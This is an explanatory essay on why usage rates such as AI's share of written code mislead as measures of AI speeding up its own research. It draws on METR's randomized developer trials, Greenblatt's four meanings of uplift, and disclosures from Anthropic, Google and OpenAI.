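# Why usage rates mislead as measures of AI speeding up its own development

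## What it means for AI to speed up AI research

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own models to help build the next ones. Their programmers ask a model to write code, find bugs, run experiments and summarize results. The companies publish usage rates, such as the share of staff who use AI or the share of new code that a model wrote. Acceleration is how much faster the work goes with AI than the same people would have managed without it. Usage rates don't measure this difference, though many readers take a high rate as a sign that AI is already speeding up its own development.

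Programmers can use AI tools widely without working faster. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), a yearly questionnaire from a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, and that 51% of professional developers used them daily. The survey ran from 29 May to 23 June, according to the trade magazine ADTmag (2026). But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools from the first half of that year.

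Both results can be true, because Stack Overflow counted users while Becker and colleagues timed tasks. Their study was a randomized trial in which a simulated coin flip decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The two groups of tasks should therefore be alike on average in everything else, so the researchers can attribute a difference in time to AI. The result of a small trial can still be too high or too low by chance, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Speed uplift is how many times faster people do a task with AI than without it. If a trial estimates the uplift at 1.1, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.3, the data are consistent with a slight slowdown as well as a clear gain.

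A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow's respondents may not represent all programmers, because Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Trials have this problem too. In a later study by METR (2026), the nonprofit behind the 2025 trial, 30% to 50% of developers told the researchers that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, so it probably underestimates the benefit.

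### The work of AI research

Suppose a researcher wonders whether a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. Someone has to write the test code, collect the data, run the test on many chips, watch for crashes, work out what the scores mean and decide what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) in a similar way, into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Most leading companies split the work between two jobs that overlap a good deal. Research scientists mainly choose hypotheses and interpret surprising results, and research engineers mainly write code and keep experiments running.

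After many such rounds, a large final training run produces the model that the public sees. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024, and that about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies are 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, generating data and other research. A company's experiment compute is the computing power it uses for research experiments, as distinct from final runs.

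Writing code is one part of AI research, and some other parts take just as long when coding gets faster. A researcher who gets a program in ten minutes instead of a day still waits three days for an experiment that needs three days of computing.

### Why forecasters care

Better AI can help people make still better AI, and this loop might feed on itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where researchers, policy experts and forecasters discussed how this could go. In the most dramatic scenario, AI takes over more and more of the research, the boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold, and human involvement drops towards zero. The loop could also fizzle out if AI adds too little research to drive further gains in capability. Other participants expected bottlenecks, citing Amdahl's law, a rule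 from computer science that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up come to limit the pace of the whole.

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* challenges the bottleneck view with a thought experiment about a laboratory that has today's computing power but fewer researchers and much less time to work in. It argues that anyone who expects this laboratory to discover far less than today's laboratories should also expect a laboratory full of fast automated researchers to discover far more.

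The stakes are high on either view. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated research would compress many years of progress into months. Chan and colleagues point out that governments and other institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it. Faster progress would also leave the staff of AI companies less time to check what their own systems had produced.

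Early evidence may not settle the matter. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain away contrary data. One observer sees a newly automated task as a source of further acceleration, while another sees it as one more easy task finished before the hard ones. But some of the confusion is avoidable, because it comes from treating a measure of one thing as a measure of another.

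### From use to AI progress

Five quantities lie between a programmer opening an AI tool and a model improving sooner than it otherwise would.

| Quantity | What it measures | What the step to the next quantity depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rate | The share of people who use AI, or the share of code or work attributed to it | Whether AI saves time once people have written instructions, waited and checked the output |
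| Speed uplift | How many times faster a given task goes with AI than without it | How much the task matters, and which new tasks people take on because AI made them cheap |
| Value uplift | How many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI than without it | Whether colleagues, code review and experiment compute keep pace |
| Research progress | How fast researchers find better methods | How much of the improvement in models comes from better methods, and how much from larger training runs |
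| Overall AI progress | How fast models improve from all causes | |

Converting a number measured at one row for use at the next requires information that the number does not contain. One such conversion is from speed to value. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings of roughly 1.5 to 13 times for seven METR staff members on tasks they did with Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. The analysis treats these factors as a soft upper limit on the increase in value, since people who finish some tasks ten times faster probably do not create ten times as much value.

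The value uplift can also be larger than the speed uplift. METR (2026) shows in a separate note that if people spend their time sensibly, the speed uplift on their old mix of tasks is a lower bound on the value uplift, because it leaves out what they gain by shifting hours towards work that AI has made faster.

One person's extra output may have to wait for someone else to process it. At Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck when staff began to produce more code. Even if all staff work faster, research may not necessarily speed up in proportion, because experiments also need computing power. To model this, economists use a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of its inputs.

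Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives three different figures for the company in spring 2026. In May, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much as they would without AI. The first figure is a usage rate, the second measures the amount of code, and the third is an opinion about output. Even if all three are accurate, none directly measures research progress.

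### Four meanings of "uplift"

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four meanings of "uplift" in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to figures that Anthropic published about its Mythos Preview model. A hypothetical team shows how much the choice of meaning matters.

In this example, the team has enough computing power for everything and ten people who work 400 hours a week in total. Without AI, an experiment takes 40 hours, half of them on coding, so the team runs ten a week. AI cuts the coding from 20 hours to 5, a speed uplift of 4, but doesn't change the other 20 hours. An experiment now takes 25 hours, so the team could run 16 a week. It runs 14 and spends the remaining 50 hours on dashboards and tidying up that would have taken 440 hours without AI. The managers think these extras are worth about as much as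 two more experiments.

**Serial labour acceleration** is the factor by which everyone would have to speed up in all their work, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, to be as useful without AI as they are with it. The team's week used to be worth ten experiments and is now worth 16, so its serial labour acceleration is 1.6. Greenblatt cares most about this measure. If he believed that Anthropic had a serial labour acceleration of 4, his median forecast for an AI that can automate coding would move from about four years away to about 1.3 years away.

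**Parallel labour acceleration** is the factor by which the staff would have to grow, again without AI, if the newcomers had the same skills and knowledge as existing staff. Twenty people could run 20 experiments a week, but they would start many of them before seeing the earlier results that should have shaped them. If the managers think those 20 experiments are worth 16 well-ordered ones, the team's parallel labour acceleration is 2.

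Adding people helps less than making people faster, because some steps have to follow one another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements.

**Current work acceleration** is how many times as long last week's work would have taken without AI. The fourteen experiments would have taken 40 hours each, or 560 hours, and the dashboards and tidying another 440. That makes 1,000 hours, against the 400 the team worked, so the acceleration is 2.5. This is far above 1.6 because the dashboards and tidying make up 44% of the 1,000 hours but only an eighth of the value.

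**The fraction of work done by AI** has no single definition, but one common version is the share of lines of code that AI writes. Say each experiment needs 1,000 lines, of which AI writes 800, and AI also writes all 14,000 lines of the extras. Then AI wrote 25,200 of the week's 28,000 lines, or 90%. Concluding that people now do a tenth of the work and are therefore ten times as productive would overstate this team's productivity by a factor of more than six. Greenblatt finds it hard to convert such a fraction into any of the other notions, and considers AI doing 90% of the work far less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration.

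A higher share of AI-written code would not speed the team up much either. If AI wrote every line instantly, each experiment would still take 20 hours of other work. The team could run 20 experiments a week, so a usage rate of 100% would give a serial labour acceleration of 2.

A usage rate can also understate the speedup. Suppose the same ten people have an AI that writes no code and only reads their plans before they launch experiments. Half of their experiments used to fail because of mistakes in the plan, and the AI now catches every such mistake in time for the team to fix it. The team gets ten usable results a week instead of five. AI's share of the code is zero, but without AI everyone would have to work twice as fast to get as many results.

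## What usage rates count

Published usage rates measure three different things. Surveys count the people who use AI. Companies that track their code count the lines that AI wrote. Since September 2026, Anthropic has also published an estimate of the share of its research and development that AI leads.

Readers easily mistake one kind of usage rate for another. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected a viral post claiming that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents", meaning programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The 80% was the share of the code Anthropic merged in May that AI had written. At a company where AI writes 80% of the code, every engineer might use agents a little, or a few heavy users might account for nearly all of the AI-written code.

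### The share of people who use AI

The 84% usage rate in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey includes people who only planned to start using AI. Of the 33,662 people who answered the question, 47.1% used AI tools daily, 17.7% weekly and 13.7% monthly or less often. Another 5.3% did not use them but planned to soon. Without that last group the rate falls to 78.5%, which still counts a programmer who works with AI all day the same as one who tries it every few weeks.

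Any rise in reported AI use between Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 surveys could come partly from a change in the question's wording. According to Our World in Data, surveys before 2026 asked about AI tools in the respondent's "development process", while the 2026 survey asked about AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work, with a box to tick for each kind. Our World in Data counts everyone who ticked at least one kind as a user. A programmer who uses a chatbot only to draft emails could therefore have truthfully answered no in 2025 and ticked a box in 2026.

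Most programmers now use AI, however the survey question is worded. In a January 2026 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming software, 90% of developers said they regularly used at least one AI tool at work. The share can be higher still inside an AI company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, reported on OpenAI's figures for its own coding agent and pointed out that all the data came from the company. Even if the 98% is right, OpenAI's staff could hand Codex ten times as much work next year and the rate would rise by two points at most.

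### The share of code that AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved the AI-generated code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) contrasts this with a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software. Sonar asked 1,149 technology professionals about the code they had committed or contributed in 2025, and on average they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of it. Sonar's figure is much lower even though its definition is broader, since it includes code that people wrote with a lot of help from AI. The two figures cover different programmers and partly different periods, and Sonar's relies on what people remembered.

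Anthropic's figure of more than 80% for May 2026 has a narrower definition than Google's. It is the percentage of lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Merging means adding code to the shared codebase, where colleagues and products come to depend on it. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025.

Anthropic gives two reasons why this method understates Claude's part. Its attribution system misses some lines that Claude wrote, and the lines it does not credit to Claude include some that no person wrote, such as code that ordinary software generates. For example, suppose the system attributes 80 of 100 merged lines to Claude, and that of the other 20, people typed 10, Claude wrote 5, and ordinary software generated 5. Claude's measured share is 80%, but Claude wrote 85 of the 95 lines that came from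 Claude or a person, which is 89%.

Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code. A researcher might have AI write a short script to draw one graph, then run it only once. Scripts like this never reach the shared codebase, so the 80% figure doesn't include them.

An earlier dispute centred on the same distinction. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that this was now "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it was true on many teams, not uniformly. Journalists reported the first half of the answer. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* compared Amodei's public statements with private conversations with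 Anthropic staff and concluded that the claim was wrong for the company as a whole. A minority of teams had probably reached 90% of merged lines, while the company average was more like 50%. The share was probably closer to 90% if the count included all code that was at all useful, including scripts that ran once.

These were an outsider's estimates, but an average of about 50% in late 2025 fits well between the low single digits of early 2025 and the 80% of May 2026. Changing what is counted could therefore move the rate by about 40 percentage points at the same company in the same month. Redwood Research urged Anthropic to publish the number in a formal document that stated exactly what it covered, and Anthropic's 2026 definition partly meets that request.

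In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Some of the rise since May may come from a broader definition, because "code contributions" could cover more than lines merged into production. Outsiders can seldom check such details. Toner and colleagues observe that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company disclosures.

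### The share of work that AI leads

A share of code leaves out the parts of research that produce no code, such as deciding which experiment to run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tries to cover the whole process. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. Epoch AI described the list as a first attempt.

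IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic made its own estimate. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much of it AI handled. A separate Claude model used the findings to assign a level from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. The levels between them range from assistance through collaboration to AI leading the work. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervise.

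Measured this way, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, gives the starting figure as 1% in March. Claude worked at the collaboration level or higher on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous on none of it.

Anthropic's scale is a better measure of how far automation has gone than a share of code. A tool that completes a programmer's half-typed lines and an agent that tracks down the cause of a failed training run may both produce 200 lines, which count equally in a share of code but fall at different levels on the scale. The scale also has more room to rise, because if AI ever led all of the work, or did all of it without people, that would be a far bigger change than AI typing all of the code.

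The speed of the rise can mislead, however, because work counts towards the 26% only once it crosses a threshold. Suppose a task qualifies when AI handles more than half of its steps. If AI handled 40% of the steps in February and 60% in August, the task would go from not counting at all to counting in full. When many tasks are close to the threshold, a modest improvement in the model can push many of them over it within a few months.

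Using Claude as the judge is a more serious problem. Claude assessed work it had taken part in, from records that probably favour AI. An agent logs every step it takes, but two researchers who talk each other out of a bad idea over lunch may leave no record, so a judge that relies on documents could easily miss their contribution. If Anthropic keeps the same judging model and instructions, the error may be similar from month to month, which would make the trend more trustworthy than the level. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor measures like this one.

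The result also depends on how kinds of task are weighted. If AI leads 26 out of 100 kinds of task, its share is 26% when each kind counts equally. But if those 26 kinds used to take up a tenth of researchers' time, its share weighted by hours is 10%. Weighting by importance could give a higher or lower figure.

### Why a share cannot measure speed

Suppose two software teams each used to spend 40 hours on a new feature. Each feature takes 1,000 lines of code, and AI now writes 900 of them for both teams. One team builds web pages, which resemble millions of pages in the AI model's training data. The other maintains a bank's old payment system, which has many rules that nobody wrote down.

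| Hours per feature | Either team before AI | Web team with AI | Bank team with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Writing code by hand | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Instructing the AI | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Checking and repairing its code | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Both teams have a usage rate of 90%, but the web team is twice as fast as before and the bank team is no faster. The bank team uses all the time it saves on typing to explain the system to the AI and repair the results. If a better model halved the hours the bank team spends on instructing and checking, a feature would take 26.5 hours. The team's speed uplift would rise from 1 to about 1.5, and its usage rate would still be 90%.

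Checking takes a lot of time in practice too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many build tools to monitor the agents instead. The share of code written by AI doesn't reflect any of this effort, because a line counts the same whether an engineer studied it for an hour or never looked at it.

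A usage rate also can't rise above 100%, so once it gets there, it doesn't reflect further speedups and understates how useful AI is. Suppose that AI takes over the web team's last 100 lines and each feature now takes 17 hours. If a later model's code is reliable enough to check in one hour instead of five, the total drops to 13 hours. The team is now three times as fast as before AI, but its usage rate was already 100% with the earlier model.

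AI's share of the code also doesn't measure how much code the team produces. A team whose code is 90% AI-written can be producing as much as before while typing only a tenth of it, or typing as much as before and producing ten times as much. By Anthropic's counts, Claude's share of the code rose only from over 80% to over 90% between May and September 2026, while code per engineer rose from 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter to more than 45 times in the third.

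Extra output, like the dashboards in the earlier example, can raise the usage rate without saving anyone time. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they reported that 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done (Anthropic, 2025).

Redwood Research guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, engineers there would be less than twice as productive, since AI lets people generate large amounts of low-value code with little effort. A reader objected that good companies review code before merging it, so the gain could be that small only if quality had collapsed, and that a gain under fourfold would be surprising. Review gives some assurance that the extra code is good, but less that it is important, because a well-written dashboard can pass review and still matter little to the research.

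### Usage beside output

A few sources give both a usage rate and a measure of output for the same people. In June 2025 Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that, by Google's own estimate, AI had raised its engineering velocity by about 10%. AI was then helping to write more than 30% of the company's new code. If engineers only wrote code, and the AI's 30% took them no time, they would have needed 70% of their former hours and been about 1.43 times as fast, compared with Google's estimate of 1.1. The difference is presumably due to the time engineers spend checking the AI's code and doing work other than coding.

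Daniotti and colleagues found a wider gap in *Who is using AI to code?*, first posted in 2025. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to recognize AI-written functions in the programming language Python, rather than asking programmers or companies about AI use. They ran it on 80 million commits, or saved sets of changes, that 200,000 developers made on the code-hosting site GitHub between 2018 and 2024. By December 2024, AI was writing an estimated 30% of the Python functions from contributors in the United States. The researchers then compared each developer's commits across quarters, which removes lasting differences in skill or diligence between developers. A developer who moved to 30% AI-written code made 2.4% more commits a quarter.

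The 2.4% estimate could be too high or too low. Classifier errors blur the difference between heavy and light AI use, which tends to shrink the measured effect. People may also use AI more in quarters when they are already busy, which would inflate it. And a commit can contain one line or a thousand, so a developer who gets more done in each commit may look no more productive. But these problems would have to be very large for the true gain to approach the 43% one might infer from a 30% share.

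Both comparisons predate the agents that now write most of the code at Google and Anthropic, so their ratios of use to output describe earlier tools. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 gives more recent figures. According to Benzinga's account of it, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the merged code, and AI had made the company's internal research significantly faster, though Anthropic judged that it was not yet twice as fast.

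Outside reviewers were less sure that the acceleration was still so limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use that July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic had the same usage rates, which did not settle the question.

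Wilmers and colleagues followed individual Anthropic employees over time and found that their output increased as they adopted new AI tools. Across the company, code per person, sales per representative and the number of contracts processed all rose. The models were improving over the same months, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from using AI more and how much from using better AI. Either way, the small effects found in 2024 and 2025 don't show that heavy use changes nothing.

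### What usage rates are good for

A company can compute usage rates every week for all its staff from records it already keeps, while a randomized trial takes months and may cover only a few dozen people. When the definition stays fixed, a series of these rates can show when working habits changed. At Anthropic, the share of merged code written by AI rose from a few percent to over 80% in about fifteen months, which dates the change far more precisely than an occasional study could.

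Low usage rates are more informative than high ones. When Claude wrote 3% of Anthropic's code, it could not have saved engineers much time by writing code, however good those lines were, though it could still have helped in other ways. A rate of 90% is consistent with both large and small time savings.

Sustained voluntary use is also evidence that the tools are worth having. People who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, and the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Programmers would be unlikely to keep a useless tool open for half the working week. The developers who kept tasks out of METR's later study rather than do them without AI also judged the tools worth having.

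People can value a tool for reasons other than speed, though, such as making work less tiring or letting them attempt things they could not do alone. The programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial did not have to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, yet they still took longer on those tasks. Use is not always fully voluntary either. Redwood Research notes that staff at an AI company may use AI as much as possible to learn how to get the most from it and to test their employer's product, which raises the usage rate more than it raises output.

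OpenAI now treats agent use as an input to research rather than a result. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its researchers were running coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their use was growing faster than other teams'. It also reported that they were contributing code faster and running more experiments. The company warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these figures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), lists agent use under "Inputs" and code changes, experiments and a capability index under "Outputs".

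Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported in October that Google's Sundar Pichai no longer considered the percentage of AI-written code a relevant measure, and that the company was tracking productivity and quality instead.

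## What randomized trials of developers found

Randomized trials can show how long the same work would have taken without AI, which usage rates leave out. Most trials of the first AI coding tools found that programmers worked faster with them, but METR's trial of early-2025 tools found that programmers worked slower. METR then started a second trial with newer tools, but by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay.

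### The first trials

GitHub Copilot, which became generally available in June 2022, suggests code while a programmer types. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it, a speed uplift of about 2.3. The estimate is imprecise. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives its 95% interval as 21% to 89% less time, or an uplift of 1.3 to 9.

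The task also suited the tool. Becker and colleagues point out that the server was very basic, that programmers could see the automated tests it had to pass, and that AI models had probably trained on many similar programs.

Later experiments randomly assigned access to Copilot among developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that, across 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained most. A completed task was a pull request, a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and merge.

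This result is also imprecise. Thomas (2026), in *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, a German overview of the evidence, calculates from the published standard error that the true gain could plausibly be between 6% and 46%. Only Microsoft's result was clearly larger than its margin of error. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites separate estimates for two of the companies, of 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture.

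Pull requests, like commits, are a poor measure of output, because a developer who splits one job into two doubles the count without doing extra work. Google avoided this problem in the summer of 2024 by giving 96 of its developers the same task. Thomas reports that the task took an average of 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, which gives an uplift of 1.19. The researchers estimated a 21% gain but warned that their confidence interval was large.

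### METR's early-2025 trial

METR wanted to study real work, as the company experiments had, but with a measure that AI could not inflate. Its 16 developers worked on open-source projects they already knew well. On average, they had contributed to these projects for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects averaged about ten years old and more than 1.1 million lines of code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, counts METR's trial as the first independent randomized trial among the works it covers.

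Each developer listed real bug reports, feature requests and other tasks, splitting any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a coin flip decided whether they could use it. Because the list was already fixed, nobody could look more productive by splitting the same work into smaller tasks. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

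The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but part of this gap was bad luck. Judging by the developers' own forecasts, the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks on the AI side. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the following equation:

log(T) = a + b × AI + d × log(F) + error

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. Because the equation includes F, b measures the effect of AI on tasks that looked equally hard beforehand. The equation uses logarithms, so e raised to the power b is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it. If b is 0.174, the ratio is 1.19, which means tasks took 19% longer with AI.

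The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% more time taken. Expressed as a speed uplift, the estimate is 0.84, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.98, so even the most favourable end is a slight slowdown. A method that also accounted for random variation in which developers took part gave a somewhat wider interval.

Becker and colleagues then checked whether their measurement method explained the slowdown. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on the developers' own reports. Some tasks had not been through review when the study ended, but even under extreme assumptions about how long their reviews would take, the slowdown was 14% to 23%. Developers who completed every task assigned to them were 21% slower with AI. Developers used AI in only 3 of the 54 labelled recordings where the rules forbade it.

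### Feeling faster

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes with it and later thought they had needed 80, but the trial's estimate was 119.

Outside experts were even further off. Becker and colleagues described the projects and the study design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

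The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times, perhaps partly because a developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken by hand.

Domenic Denicola, one of the 16 developers, wrote an essay about taking part. Denicola is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and did 19 tasks, nine with AI allowed, over about a month of weekends. The AI agents did not follow conventions used in neighbouring files. Google's Gemini model would not implement one feature without adding a constant that doesn't exist in the web standard. Denicola found that getting an agent to write dozens of similar tests was more fun than typing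 them, but probably no faster.

One of the AI tasks took Denicola more than four hours instead of the forecast 30 minutes. Denicola first wondered whether the coin flips had been unlucky, then noticed that the forecasts had missed in both directions, with and without AI, and decided to trust the average over a few memorable cases.

People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. In the 2023 Copilot trial, programmers estimated their gain at about 35%, while the measured gain was 56%. But in another trial that Thomas describes, a large software company followed 106 developers for three weeks. The researchers found no change in the number of code changes or pull requests, or in the time spent, yet 84% of participants reported positive changes in their daily work.

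No fixed reduction would correct all of these reports. Halving every reported gain, for example, would have made the Copilot estimate less accurate, and it would still have shown a speedup in METR's trial, where AI slowed developers down.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five and evidence against six, and could not settle the other ten. Many of the tests compared small groups of tasks, so the researchers treat the results as suggestive.

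Three of the five possible explanations for the slowdown concern the setting. Developers lost more time on tasks where they rated themselves as experts, since their expertise left AI little to add. The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI did worse on such projects. The work also relied on unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay so that old data would still work. AI could help a lot where these conditions didn't hold. One developer who had never used a certain feature of the version-control system Git estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

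The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI code. In the recordings where developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

None of this would have slowed the developers down if they had stopped using AI whenever it made a task take longer, as the rules allowed. Becker and colleagues therefore count the developers' optimism as the fifth cause.

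The trial offers little evidence that inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown, although only 44% of participants had used it before. Developers with earlier Cursor experience were slowed about as much as the rest, and performance did not clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours initially appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported more than 100 hours of earlier experience. Including that person's tasks reduced the estimated speedup for the over-50-hour group to roughly zero, but two developers are too few to show how extensive practice affects speed.

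The evidence is mixed on whether the developers took longer with AI because they did more work. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use it, though this difference could easily be chance. But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the others, and we would expect them to be slowed more if bigger tasks explained the result.

After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, perhaps because working with it took less effort or because they still believed it saved them time.

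### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code had become common. It covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The new participants worked on a wider mix of projects, including smaller and newer ones. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the raw results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them.

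| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed uplift | Interval for the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

A minus sign in the table means that tasks took less time with AI. METR's post uses the sign the same way when it calls the result for returning developers "a speedup of -18%", although a negative speedup would literally be a slowdown. Denicola's essay uses the opposite convention, so the interval it gives for the first trial, −40% to −2%, means that tasks took longer with AI.

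*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrected posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. The figure covers only the ten returning developers, and its interval includes a 9% slowdown. If accurate, an 18% reduction in time would be a speed uplift of 1.22, since someone who needs 82 minutes instead of 100 works 22% faster.

The returning developers did better with AI than the full group had in early 2025, which is consistent with AI tools having improved. New developers gained less than returning ones, even though some worked on younger projects, where AI might be expected to help more. Both late-2025 intervals are wide enough that the difference between new and returning developers could be due to chance.

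### Why METR distrusted its own result

The participants were no longer a representative sample of experienced developers. More of the developers METR approached said they would not want to do half their work without AI. Those who declined to take part were probably the ones who expected AI to help most, so the trial measured the less enthusiastic developers.

Some developers who did take part held tasks back. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand, because they might be randomly assigned to work without AI. The data therefore left out tasks that, by this developer's estimate, AI would have sped up tenfold.

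Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to 3.6 hours each and the other four to one hour each. The measured gain then depends on which tasks the developer submits.

| Tasks submitted | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Change in time | Speed uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 | 25.6 | −36% | 1.56 |
| All but two of the AI-suited tasks | 32 | 23.6 | −26% | 1.36 |
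| None of the AI-suited tasks | 24 | 21.6 | −10% | 1.11 |

Randomization cannot correct for tasks left off the list, because only listed tasks are randomized. The last row would be accurate for six of the developer's tasks but misleading about the developer's work as a whole.

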